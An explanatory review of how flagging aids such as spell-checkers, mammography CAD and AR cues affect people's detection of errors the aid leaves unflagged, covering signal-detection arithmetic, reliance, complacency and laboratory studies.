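# Missed errors where an attention-directing aid shows no flag

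## How flagging aids err, and what an unflagged region contains

An attention-directing aid inspects material and marks places for a person to look at. The most familiar one is a word processor's spell-checker, which underlines suspect words. Radiologists use software that marks possible tumours on mammograms, and newer programs shade the sentences they score as doubtful in a machine-written answer. Each mark is a flag. The person decides whether anything is wrong at the flagged place and is also responsible for everything the aid left unmarked.

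An editor might check a long report in which software has shaded about forty passages as doubtful. The editor looks up every shaded passage, corrects several, reads the rest at an ordinary pace and approves the report. A wrong date in an unshaded paragraph is printed. The editor might have missed it in a copy with no shading too, but researchers in several fields have found that people sometimes miss unmarked errors more often with an aid than without one. Explaining how that could happen, and how anyone could tell, starts with how the aid itself errs.

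### Four outcomes and a threshold

An item (a word, a line, a patch of an X-ray) either contains an error or is sound, and the aid either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A flag on an error is a hit, and a flag on a sound item is a false alarm. An error without a flag is an aid miss, and a sound item without a flag is a correct silence.

Two rates summarise an aid's record. The hit rate is the share of real errors it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Medical papers usually call the hit rate "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Because sound items normally far outnumber errors, a small false-alarm rate can still produce more false flags than true ones.

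Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, apply the four outcomes twice, once to the aid's output and once to the person's final decision. An aid miss is an error the software leaves unflagged, and a user miss is an error the person fails to report or correct. An aid miss becomes a user miss only if the person also overlooks the error. A person can also miss a flagged error, for instance by dismissing the flag.

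Most aids work by giving each item a score and flagging those that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and produces more false alarms; raising it does the reverse. Unless the scores separate errors from sound items perfectly, no setting gets rid of both kinds of mistake. Gadala and colleagues built a simulated spell-checker with two settings to study the trade. Their easier passages each contained 13 misspelled words. The sensitive setting marked all 13, along with 9 correct words. The stricter setting marked 7 of the misspellings, left 6 unmarked, and marked 3 correct words. The software thus makes nine mistakes per passage either way, and a tally of its mistakes would rate the two settings as equal. Yet with the sensitive setting the unmarked text held none of these misspellings, and with the stricter one it held six. (Which setting served people better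 depended on their ability and on the difficulty of the passage.)

### A worked example

Suppose a text has 1,000 lines and 20 are wrong, an error prevalence of 2%. An aid with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 16 of the 20 wrong lines and 49 of the 980 sound ones. About 25% of the 65 flagged lines are therefore wrong. Of the 935 unflagged lines, 4 are wrong, or about 0.4%.

The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that a line is correct, and it lowers the chance of an error from 2% to roughly a fifth of that. In general, if *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*). Here that factor is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which reduces the odds from 20:980 to 4:931. About one in four flagged lines contains an error, compared with one in 234 unflagged lines and one in 50 lines overall. It makes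 sense for a reader with an hour to spend much of it on the 65 flagged lines.

The 4 errors are still in the text, though. Flagging has only sorted the lines into a small group with many errors and a large group with few, and whether the person catches the 4 depends on how they read the large group.

If a higher threshold lowers the hit rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, the aid flags 12 wrong lines and about 10 sound ones, so more than half of its flags are now correct. It leaves 978 lines unflagged, of which 8, or about 0.8%, are wrong. A person who judges the aid by its flags, which are the easy part to check, would think better of it at this setting, even though it misses twice as many errors as at the lower threshold.

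The chance that an unflagged line is wrong also depends on prevalence, although the factor of 0.21 does not. If half of the 1,000 lines were wrong, the original aid would leave 100 errors among 575 unflagged lines, or 17%. Experimenters often use material in which about half the items contain a target, because they need enough targets to count. An unflagged item in such material is far more likely to contain a target than one in most ordinary work, so a habit of trusting unflagged items that is sensible at a prevalence of 2% can look reckless at 50%.

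### Which errors remain

An aid tends to miss particular kinds of error, whereas the arithmetic treats all errors as equally likely to escape. In Gadala and colleagues' study, the stricter spell-checker left six misspellings unmarked on an easier passage. Five were homophones, real words in the wrong place, such as "there" for "their", a pattern the experimenters built in for realism. An aid with a respectable average hit rate can therefore leave an unflagged region in which one kind of error is heavily concentrated.

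This problem is harder to fix in aids that score the output of language models. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for spans of generated text, notes that consistency-based uncertainty scores are lowest for confident hallucinations, where a model repeats the same false claim in every sampled answer. Lowering the threshold helps little, because if a false claim scores lower than most of the sound text, the aid would have to flag most of the sound text to catch it.

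*SpanUQ* also cautions that a user who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder "has been checked, which it has not". Inferring from a missing flag that text has been checked and found correct is implied verification. The paper raises this as a risk for designers to avoid but does not measure what readers conclude, so the size of the effect in prose and code needs separate evidence.

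Some unflagged text was never assessed. Google's Gemini assistant has a feature that compares statements in its answers with web search results. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a green highlight means the search found similar content, and an orange highlight means it found differing content or nothing relevant. A statement may have no highlight because there was too little information to evaluate it, or because it was not meant as a factual claim. The feature also skips certain content, such as code and tables.

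Suppose the aid in the worked example skips 250 of the 1,000 lines in this way, and errors are spread evenly. Of the 750 lines it processes, about 701 are unflagged and contain 3 errors, the same 0.4% as before. The 250 skipped lines contain 5 errors, still 2%. The two groups look identical to a reader. An unflagged region can therefore include lines the aid only appears to have processed, while the hit rate describes only the lines it did process.

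### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an aid in two ways, which Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) gave the names now in general use, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a flag when one appears. Reliance is treating the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other. An editor complies by looking up every shaded passage, and relies on the aid by reading unshaded paragraphs faster because they are unshaded.

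Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012) that an ideal user's compliance should depend on the aid's positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged item is a target. Reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the probability that an unflagged item is sound. In the 1,000-line example, these values are about 25% and 99.6%.

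Wiczorek and colleagues also give the two terms a numerical form. Their measure starts from the criterion, written *c*, which expresses how much evidence a person demands before reporting a target:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The rates here are the person's own, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. A higher criterion, *c*, means more reluctance to report a target. Compliance is the person's criterion without an aid minus the criterion when the aid signals a target. Reliance is the criterion when the aid signals no target minus the criterion without an aid. Zero reliance means that the person is as ready to report a target when the aid signals no target as when there is no aid. Both measures need blocks of trials with no aid to establish the unaided criterion.

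In their experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Two groups received "no threat" signals that were right 90% of the time. The "threat" signals were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Only the group with the 95% signals relied on the "no threat" signals, although these were equally accurate for both groups. People seem to judge the absence of a flag partly by how accurate the flags are. The stricter threshold in the worked example can lead to the same error. The result may not carry over unchanged to a marked-up document, because the "no threat" signal in this experiment was a visible green cue, while an unflagged passage has no mark at all.

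Relying on an aid is not in itself a fault. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that users of a good aid are right to think a target is probably absent when there is no prompt, and that acting on this correct belief can still lead them to miss a target the aid has missed. Complacency means checking the aid's output less than its error rate and the consequences of errors warrant. A count of missed errors cannot establish complacency on its own, because it doesn't show how much checking was warranted.

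### Comparing the same errors with and without the aid

One way to test whether an aid makes people miss more of the errors it leaves unflagged is to have a reader check the same 1,000 lines without the aid and then, after a long interval, with it. The table gives invented results for such a test.

| | 16 errors the aid flags | 4 errors the aid misses | All 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without the aid | 11 | 3 | 14 |
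| Found with the aid | 15 | 1 | 16 |

The aid improves the reader's total score, from 14 errors found to 16. But in the unflagged lines, user misses rise from one to three. The total does not show this loss because the gain on flagged errors outweighs it, as it often will when the hit rate is high.

Splitting the aided results into flagged and unflagged errors is not enough either, because it doesn't show whether the aid caused the misses. With the aid, the reader finds 94% of the flagged errors and 25% of the unflagged ones. If the 4 unflagged errors were hard, and the reader had also found only one of them without the aid, these results would be the same even though the aid had done no harm in the unflagged lines. Any study of this question should therefore count user misses separately for flagged and unflagged errors, and compare each count with the misses on the same errors when people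 had no aid. This requires sorting the unaided results in the same way, by what the aid flags or would have flagged.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 with cancer, together with the output of a marking aid. The aid had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed marks only in the wrong areas on 11, and placed no marks on 9. Readers did badly on the cancers without a correct mark, which could mean that the aid had misled them or that those cancers were hard for people and software alike. To investigate, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without the aid, and sorted the answers into the same three groups. The results gave some support to both explanations, but the unaided readers still did better on the cancers that the aid had missed.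 Because the researchers planned the second study after seeing the results of the first, they could not randomly assign readers to the two studies, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

Having the same person read the same material both ways removes that difficulty, and it allows a finer analysis. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, call a decision aided if the reader gets the case right only with the aid, and hindered if the reader gets it right only without. Cases that the reader gets right both times cancel out, which leaves

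P(right with aid) − P(right without aid) = P(aided) − P(hindered)

An average effect of zero may mean that the aid changed nothing, or that it helped and hindered equally often. In a British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases with and without the aid, and there was no significant average effect. A reanalysis of the data found that most readers did better with the aid on easier cancers, while the few best readers did worse with it on harder ones. The reanalysis was exploratory, and the lines between easy and hard cancers, and between better and weaker readers, were drawn after the data had been seen. It is therefore better evidence that averages can hide such effects than of their exact size. Experts also change their minds between two readings of the same case for reasons unrelated to an aid, so some switches in either direction will be noise.

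Gadala and colleagues distinguish correct detection from correct result. A person who changes "ellicit" to "elicit" where the sentence needs "illicit" has detected the error but left the text wrong. This is a user miss if misses are scored by result, but not if they are scored by detection. Either method is defensible, provided that the same one is used for aided and unaided readings.

Misses are also hard to study because good aids produce few of them. The British trial included only about 16 cases in which the aid had failed to mark a cancer, too few for the analysis Alberdi and colleagues planned, so they assembled a set in which the aid had missed 20 of 30 cancers. Their readers had all taken part in the trial and knew the aid as a sensitive one, and nobody told them about the higher miss rate. Any reliance they brought with them therefore suited a more sensitive aid than the one they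 were now using.

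## What theory predicts about unflagged errors

Comparing how often people miss the same errors with and without an aid can show that they miss more of the unflagged ones when the aid is running, but not why. The reader may have barely looked at the error because a nearby flag held their attention. They may have looked but wanted more evidence before calling it an error, or stopped reading carefully before they reached it. They may also have trusted the aid and put their effort elsewhere. Each explanation has a theory behind it, and these theories differ on when people should miss more unflagged errors and what should prevent this. Most of the supporting experiments used simple displays of letters, shapes or faint patches, so applying their results to a marked-up document takes some extrapolation.

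### Attention drawn to the flag

People cannot fully process everything in view at once, so they attend to some places at the expense of others. An item that differs sharply from its neighbours in colour, size, orientation or motion tends to capture attention (Wolfe, 2023, *Visual Search*). Designers usually make flags stand out in these ways. A bright box may therefore hold a radiologist's attention while a tumour elsewhere on the image gets only a glance, an effect known as attention narrowing.

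Johnson, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *Endogenous cueing effects for detection*, call the underlying hypothesis selective perception. On this view attention is a limited resource that improves perception wherever a person directs it. At unflagged places the person becomes worse at telling errors from sound material, which researchers measure as a drop in sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

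The rates are the person's own, as in the formula for the criterion. Extra time should undo the loss, because people can turn their attention elsewhere once they have dealt with the flag. The flag's appearance should also affect the loss, even between two aids with identical hit and false-alarm rates. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues predicted that when a headset overlays cues on the wearer's view, a wrong cue would mislead people more if it was an arrow pointing straight at an object than if it was a small map or a picture of the target.

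A conspicuous mark does not always capture attention. In *The footprints of visual attention during search* (2004), observers looked for a bright target that might appear in one of eight locations, against random visual noise. Sometimes a box surrounded the only location where the target could be. At other times, boxes surrounded the seven locations where it could not be. The researchers related the noise in each image to the observers' answers to work out which parts of the display had influenced them. Only the relevant location had a detectable influence, with or without a box around it, so the observers could evidently ignore seven boxes and use the one unmarked location. But they knew for certain that the boxed locations were empty, whereas someone working with a real aid has no such certainty and has good reason to look at the flags.

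### A higher standard of evidence

Perception might stay the same everywhere while the person needs more evidence to report an error at unflagged places. In signal detection theory, errors supply more evidence on average than sound items do, and the criterion *c*, which sets how much evidence a person needs, can vary across the page. Johnson and colleagues use the term "selective decision" for the hypothesis that a cue changes how people weigh evidence from each location but not the evidence itself.

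The ideal version of such a person is a Bayesian observer, who combines what they see with how likely an error was at that place to begin with. An unflagged place starts with lower odds of an error, so it takes more evidence to justify a report. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal spread for errors and sound items, the best criterion at unflagged places is higher than the unaided one by

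(1/*d*′) × ln[(1 − *F*)/(1 − *H*)]

where *H* is the aid's hit rate and *F* its false-alarm rate.

Without an aid, a reader with a *d*′ of 2 might find 84% of errors and wrongly query 16% of sound items. This balance is the best one if the harm of a missed error exactly offsets the rarity of errors. If the reader then uses the aid from the 1,000-line example, which has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best criterion at unflagged places rises by 0.78. With that criterion, the reader finds 59% of the errors there and queries only 4% of the sound items, even though the reader's eyesight and attention are unchanged. Detection falls less for easier errors, from 93% to 84% with a *d*′ of 3. The calculation assumes that the errors the aid misses are no harder for the reader than the rest. If they are harder, the reader will find fewer of them.

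Selective decision predicts that people will make fewer reports, both correct and false, at unflagged places, while their sensitivity stays the same. Unlike selective perception, it also predicts that the effect will persist when people have extra viewing time. Johnson (2018), in *Cueing effects for simple detection*, describes an early test in which Kinchla, Chen and Evert showed people four letters one after another. When a cue told participants that the target was seven times as likely to be the fourth letter as any one of the others, they detected it better there, even though they'd had time to attend to every letter. Kinchla and colleagues proposed that people weight the evidence from each position by the probability that the target is there.

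Johnson and colleagues later compared the two hypotheses. Thirteen people judged which way a faint striped patch was tilted. In one condition, the patch could appear on the left or the right, and a cue named the correct side 80% of the time. In the other, participants knew the location, but the patch could appear at either of two moments about two seconds apart, and the cue named the more likely moment. Two seconds is plenty of time to shift attention, so selective perception predicts a cueing effect only in the first condition. Accuracy was about 8 points higher after a correct cue than after an incorrect one in the first condition, and about 7 points higher in the second. The two effects did not differ statistically significantly.

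This is good evidence for selective decision in simple detection, but it may not carry over to prose. Some experiments with finer discriminations have found almost no cueing effect once people had time to shift attention. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tasks differ in how heavily they load perception, and they cite evidence that people have a limited capacity for processing words and complex objects but not simple features. Spotting a wrong clause in a contract is probably more like processing words than detecting a striped patch. Participants in their study also had to interpret the cue, a pair of small coloured squares near the centre of the screen. A mark placed directly on the suspect item could draw attention more strongly.

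### Stopping too soon

Someone might perceive perfectly well and keep a constant criterion, and still miss an error by giving up before reaching it. The simplest account of search time is the serial self-terminating model, in which a person inspects items one by one and stops on finding the target. Warden and colleagues write it as

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

Here *n* is the number of non-target items, *T* is the time needed to inspect and reject one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because, on average, people find the target halfway through the search. A perfect cue removes most of the search and leaves *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment by the same group, one such cue cut the time needed to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues estimate *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33, so people spent nearly all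 the remaining time confirming the target and responding. The model is an approximation, and Wolfe describes rival models in which people process several items at once.

The formula applies when the person finds the target. If the aid has missed it, the person needs a rule for when to stop. The traditional rule was to inspect every item, which takes *a* + *nT*. Wolfe argues that this fails because people skip items that could not be the target and don't keep a dependable record of which items they have already rejected. In more recent theories, a signal builds up during the search, and the person quits when it reaches a threshold. In one influential version, the threshold falls after each correct decision that nothing is there and rises after a miss. On this account, the threshold would seldom rise for an editor who learns of few misses.

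Stopping a search early isn't necessarily careless. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of decisions in search, treats stopping as a trade-off between saving time and risking a missed target. It also describes evidence that people give up sooner, relative to the number of items, when a display is crowded. Suppose a reader recognises 80% of the errors they inspect. If they inspect three-quarters of the unflagged places, they find 60% of the errors there. If an aid leads them to stop after 44% of those places, they find 35%, even though they still recognise 80% of the errors they inspect.

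The rarity of errors is another reason to expect early stopping. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe lists studies that found it in radiologists, airport security officers, fingerprint experts, lifeguards and students searching laboratory displays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Its meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1–30% of trials to one with targets on 40–60%. Rare targets made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and more than half of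 the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

According to the leading account, when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before identifying an item as a target, and they quit searching sooner. The prevalence effect is therefore relevant to both the decision explanation and early stopping, and the meta-analysis, which measured criterion and sensitivity, cannot show how many misses each causes. Other experiments suggest that these two changes don't explain everything. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, point out that people who continuously monitor a changing display have no separate trials to quit. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, without the matching change in false alarms that a shift in criterion should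 have produced. False alarms were few, however, so a small change could have gone undetected.

A document with many errors overall could still produce a prevalence effect in its unflagged paragraphs if people respond to the low error rate within those paragraphs. This is an inference, because the experiments varied prevalence between blocks of trials, not between regions of one page. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, and few editors get such feedback.

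Without feedback, people may decide when to stop searching based on how long their successful searches take. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) tested this in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* by adding a target to the display near where the observer was looking, at a moment they chose. How long people typically took to find targets affected when they quit. Flags make some errors very quick to find. If the same rule applies, a run of quick finds could teach a reader to give up sooner on the rest of the text, although the experiments did not test this.

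### Trust and saved effort

Careful checking is tiring, and a person who believes an aid does it well has a reason to spend the effort on something else. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately examining the underlying material. The two bodies of research had developed largely apart, and they proposed a single account of both based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

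According to *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, incorrect advice from an aid triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. An editor who changes a sound sentence because software shaded it shows automation bias, and one who skims past a wrong date because it was unshaded may show complacency.

Under this explanation, misses depend on what the reader believes about the aid. A reader who has watched the aid succeed for months should miss more unflagged errors than one who has just seen it fail, even if both see the same flags. Readers should also miss more when they are busy with other work than when they have nothing else to do. An error that the aid misses after a long run of good performance should be especially easy to overlook.

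A reader who trusts the aid may miss unflagged errors because they look less carefully, demand more evidence before reporting an error, or stop sooner. Finding that trust matters therefore doesn't refute the other three explanations. Attention narrowing could cause misses even when a reader completely distrusts the aid, if the flags are hard to ignore.

### Telling the explanations apart

A higher miss rate at unflagged places fits all four explanations. Other measurements distinguish them better, although several may apply to the same person at once.

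| Explanation | Time on unflagged places | False reports there | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn to the flag | Shorter or more superficial looks | About the same, or more | Less conspicuous flags; time to look again |
| Higher standard of evidence | Unchanged | Fewer | Learning that unflagged errors are common or costly |
| Stopping too soon | Normal at first, then none | Fewer, because the person inspects fewer places | A requirement to inspect everything |
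| Trust in the aid | Shorter, especially under a heavy workload | Usually fewer | Fewer competing tasks; recent experience of aid misses |

Eye tracking helps separate some of these explanations. Wolfe describes a scheme that Kundel and colleagues developed in 1978 to classify errors in reading X-rays. If the reader's eyes never landed on the abnormality, the miss was a search error. If they landed on it but stayed for less than half a second in total (one second for mammograms), the miss was a recognition error. If they stayed longer and the reader still didn't report it, the miss was a decision error. Early stopping should mainly add search errors, and a higher criterion should add decision errors.

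However, eye position is only a rough guide to what a person has processed. People can identify some things near where they are looking, so an abnormality their eyes never reached may have been within view. They can also fail to act on a target very close to where they are looking. In experiments with letters and with mammograms, Wolfe and colleagues found that when a target was within a degree or two of where someone was looking, the next eye movement went to it only about half the time.

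### When an aid lowers total detection

Whatever the mechanism, the loss on unflagged errors has to be set against the gain on flagged ones. Let *H* again be the aid's hit rate. Suppose that people find the errors it flags at rate *a* without the aid and rate *f* with it, and the errors it misses at rate *b* without the aid and rate *u* with it. (The *a* here has nothing to do with the one in the search formula, and *f* is not a false-alarm rate.) The aid then changes the share of all errors found by

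*H*(*f* − *a*) + (1 − *H*)(*u* − *b*)

The first term is the gain on flagged errors, and the second is normally a loss on unflagged ones. Suppose *a* = 0.75, *f* = 0.95, *b* = 0.60 and *u* = 0.35. Flagging an error then raises the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points, and leaving one unflagged lowers the chance by 25. At a hit rate of 80%, the gain is 16 points and the loss is 5, a net gain of 11. At 50%, the gain is 10 and the loss is 12.5, so the share of errors people find is 2.5 points lower than it would be without the aid.

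Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even hit rate:

*H* = (*b* − *u*)/[(*f* − *a*) + (*b* − *u*)]

With these numbers, the break-even hit rate is 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. It depends as much on how people respond as on the software. If *u* were 0.50, so that detection of unflagged errors fell by only 10 points, the aid would break even at a hit rate of 33%.

An aid that reduces total misses also changes where the remaining ones are. If the aid flags 80% of errors, a reader working alone misses 28% of all errors, and the aid would also have missed fewer than a third of those. With the aid, the reader misses 17% of all errors. Flagged errors account for 4 of those 17 points and unflagged errors for 13, so about three-quarters of the reader's remaining misses are in unflagged text.

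### Why a better aid can make each miss more dangerous

For simplicity, the calculation held *u* fixed at every hit rate, but there are several theoretical reasons to expect it to fall as the hit rate rises. A better aid leaves fewer errors among the unflagged items, which justifies a higher criterion and may lead people to stop searching sooner, and a long record of success builds trust. The Bayesian reader with a *d*′ of 2, who finds 84% of errors alone, would find 75% of the aid's misses at a hit rate of 50%, 59% at 80% and 32% at 95%, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%. Warden and colleagues make the general claim that the more reliable automation is, the more likely people are to err when it fails, though they also cite a contrary study.

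An aid with a higher hit rate can reduce the total number of missed errors even if readers miss a larger share of the unflagged ones, because it leaves fewer errors unflagged. Out of 100 errors, an aid with an 80% hit rate leaves 20 unflagged, and a reader who finds 35% of those misses 13. An aid with a 95% hit rate leaves only 5 unflagged, so the reader misses about 4 even if their detection rate for unflagged errors falls to 15%.

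Readers can miss more errors with a better aid if it improves only slightly and they check unflagged text much less carefully. If the hit rate rises from 80% to 85% and *u* drops from 0.35 to 0.10, unflagged misses increase from 13 to 13.5 per 100 errors, and the share of all errors found falls from 83% to about 82%. If the new hit rate is above 87%, unflagged misses cannot exceed the original 13, even if the reader ignores unflagged text altogether, because fewer than 13 errors are unflagged. Those few errors may still matter disproportionately if they are of a serious kind that the aid systematically misses.

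False flags can help or hinder the detection of unflagged errors. A false flag sends the reader to a part of the document they might have skimmed, where they may notice an unflagged error. Frequent false flags also lower trust in the aid, which could lead the reader to search widely again. Warden and colleagues report that people respond more strongly to an aid's false alarms than to its misses. This fits the finding by Wiczorek and colleagues that people relied on "no threat" signals only when the "threat" signals were very accurate. For the Bayesian reader, raising the aid's false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% increases detection of unflagged errors only from 59% to 65%.

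False alarms also take time to check. Suppose an editor has an hour, which is just enough to read all the unflagged text carefully, and each flag takes 30 seconds to check. Twenty flags take 10 minutes, which leaves time to read 83% of the unflagged text carefully. Eighty flags take 40 minutes, which leaves time for 33%. The same false alarms could therefore help an editor with no deadline but harm one who has only an hour.

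### Rational neglect and complacency

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to calling people complacent just for missing something. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted on the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's page *Complacency*). In their view, operators are complacent only if they check less than the optimal amount.

The Bayesian reader's results support them. When the aid's hit rate is 95%, this reader finds fewer than a third of the errors the aid misses, even though it uses the best possible criterion. Its total detection rises from 84% without the aid to 96% with it. A researcher who counted only unflagged misses would wrongly call this reader complacent.

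The test is more practical if it includes the time spent checking. Suppose a report contains 20 errors, and 20 extra minutes spent on the unflagged text would raise detection there from 35% to the unaided 60%. At a hit rate of 80%, 4 errors are unflagged, and the extra reading finds one more of them on average. At 50%, 10 errors are unflagged, and it finds 2.5 more, or one for every 8 minutes. At 95%, only one error is unflagged, and each additional error found would take 80 minutes of reading.

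If a printed error takes 30 minutes to fix, the extra reading is worth doing when the aid's hit rate is 50% or 80%, and skipping it is complacent. At 95%, skipping it is sensible. The total number of errors found doesn't show whether the reader is complacent. A reader who skips the extra reading with the 80% aid is complacent even though total detection has risen by 11 points. If a printed error took only 5 minutes to fix, skipping the extra reading would be rational with the 50% aid, even though total detection has fallen.

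Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore holds against any charge of complacency based on misses alone, but it doesn't show that people usually get the balance right. To find the optimum, an editor would need to know how many errors the aid misses and how much harm each one does. An editor who judges the aid by its flags may overrate it. The editor also saves the 20 minutes, while the printed error may harm someone else. A level of checking that is optimal for the editor can be too low for the publisher, so anyone who calls the editor complacent has to specify whose interests they are considering.

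A few researchers have tried to calculate optimal monitoring and compare people's monitoring with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable used a higher-penalty strategy, so their monitoring fell short of the optimum. But it became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency, since growing complacency should have made it worse. In the editing example, by contrast, the optimal amount of checking falls as the aid improves. Whether someone checks too little therefore depends on the task and the penalties assigned to it, and most experiments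 that report complacency would need both to justify the term.

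## Laboratory search with flags that are sometimes wrong

In a laboratory search task, the experimenter hides the targets and decides which ones the aid will flag, so researchers can study missed targets without waiting for a reliable aid to fail. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets. An aid marked some of the targets with flags, which this research usually calls cues. The cues were always right in one condition and right 75% of the time in the other.

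The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from targets they did not expect, an effect these researchers call attentional tunnelling, or attention narrowing. Both the benefit and the narrowing were smaller with the less reliable cues. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, likewise reports that when the cueing was only partly reliable, people detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object.

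People were therefore better at noticing what an aid did not flag when the aid made more mistakes. They may have trusted it less and spread their attention more widely. How conspicuous the flags were cannot be the whole explanation, because reliability changes what people believe about a cue, not how it looks. People with unreliable cues may also have had to search more of the terrain for the expected targets and come across unexpected ones on the way.

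Yeh and Wickens found that more realistic scenery increased people's reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more realistic scenes, and found no direct effect of realism on trust. People may therefore have relied on the cues more because the search was difficult than because they trusted them more.

The participants also had other tasks. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), which apparently describes the same experiment, mentions a second task that involved relating the view to the surrounding terrain, and half the participants had to navigate as well. Research on complacency predicts that people neglect unflagged places more under such a load. The sample was only 16 people, and a study that small usually detects only large effects and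 tends to overestimate the ones it detects.

Studies of displays for soldiers and pilots found a similar pattern. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied helmet-mounted displays for the US Army Research Laboratory. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared cues overlaid on the wearer's forward view with the same information on a handheld screen. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, summarises this research as showing that cues helped people find expected targets but made them more likely to overlook an uncued nuclear weapon, especially with the more immersive displays. Warden and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of head-up displays in aircraft. Pilots generally benefited when the symbols lined up with the world outside, but they were worse at detecting outside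 events that the display did not show.

### Following a wrong flag and missing an unflagged target

Yeh and Wickens's participants could overlook a target that the aid had not cued, which is a user miss at an unflagged place. They could also accept a wrongly cued object as a target, which is compliance with a false alarm rather than a miss. According to Warden, they did this 40% of the time.

People often describe both accepting a false flag and missing an unflagged target as overreliance, and a single search trial can make the two hard to separate. If a scene contains one target and the cue points elsewhere, anyone who follows the cue and ends the search makes both mistakes at once. An editor who accepts a false flag still has the rest of the document to read and can still find the unflagged errors.

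### Targets the aid never flags

Warden's dissertation includes a direct test of whether flags make people miss other things. In each of its three experiments, participants studied a picture of an ordinary object, such as a rock or a piece of metal, and then looked for it in an outdoor scene, with or without cues. Occasionally the scene also contained an explosive device, which the aid never cued. Participants had studied pictures of the devices, knew that one might appear without a cue, and had been told to give it priority over the ordinary target.

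This arrangement imitates an aid that cannot recognise certain kinds of object. Warden's example is a car display that marks pedestrians and other vehicles but cannot recognise a large pothole. The experimenter can also count how many devices people miss both when the aid cues the ordinary target and when it cues nothing.

The first experiment used photographs on a 49-inch desktop screen, with 12, 24 or 37 objects in each scene. The second showed 18 objects across a much wider scene through an augmented-reality headset, whose narrow field of view forced people to turn their heads. In the third, participants moved along a path in virtual reality with 22 objects beside it. After exclusions, the three experiments had 47, 33 and 40 participants, all psychology students at one university.

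Cues clearly helped with the ordinary targets. On the desktop, they cut the time people took from 5.0 seconds to 3.2 and the error rate from 13% to 5%. In virtual reality, the error rate fell from 45% to 15%. But with or without cues, people often missed the devices. They missed about 46% of them on the desktop and 65% with the headset, compared with roughly 10% of ordinary targets in the same scenes.

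That large gap is not evidence of attention narrowing, because the devices were rarer than the ordinary targets and people may have stopped looking once they found the object they were sent to find. The relevant comparison is between devices missed when the aid cued the ordinary target and devices missed when it gave no cue. On the desktop, people missed 48% with a cue and 43% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

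The 43% miss rate comes from very few trials. Each participant saw a device in a scene with no cue only twice, once in each half of the experiment. The 46 people in this analysis missed the device in 40 of 92 such trials, and four more misses would have erased the difference.

In the desktop data, cueing affected ordinary targets and devices differently, and this interaction was statistically significant. The interaction does not prove narrowing, because in scenes with a device, cueing cut errors on ordinary targets from 15% to 6%, a gain large enough to produce the interaction even if cueing did little or no harm to device detection.

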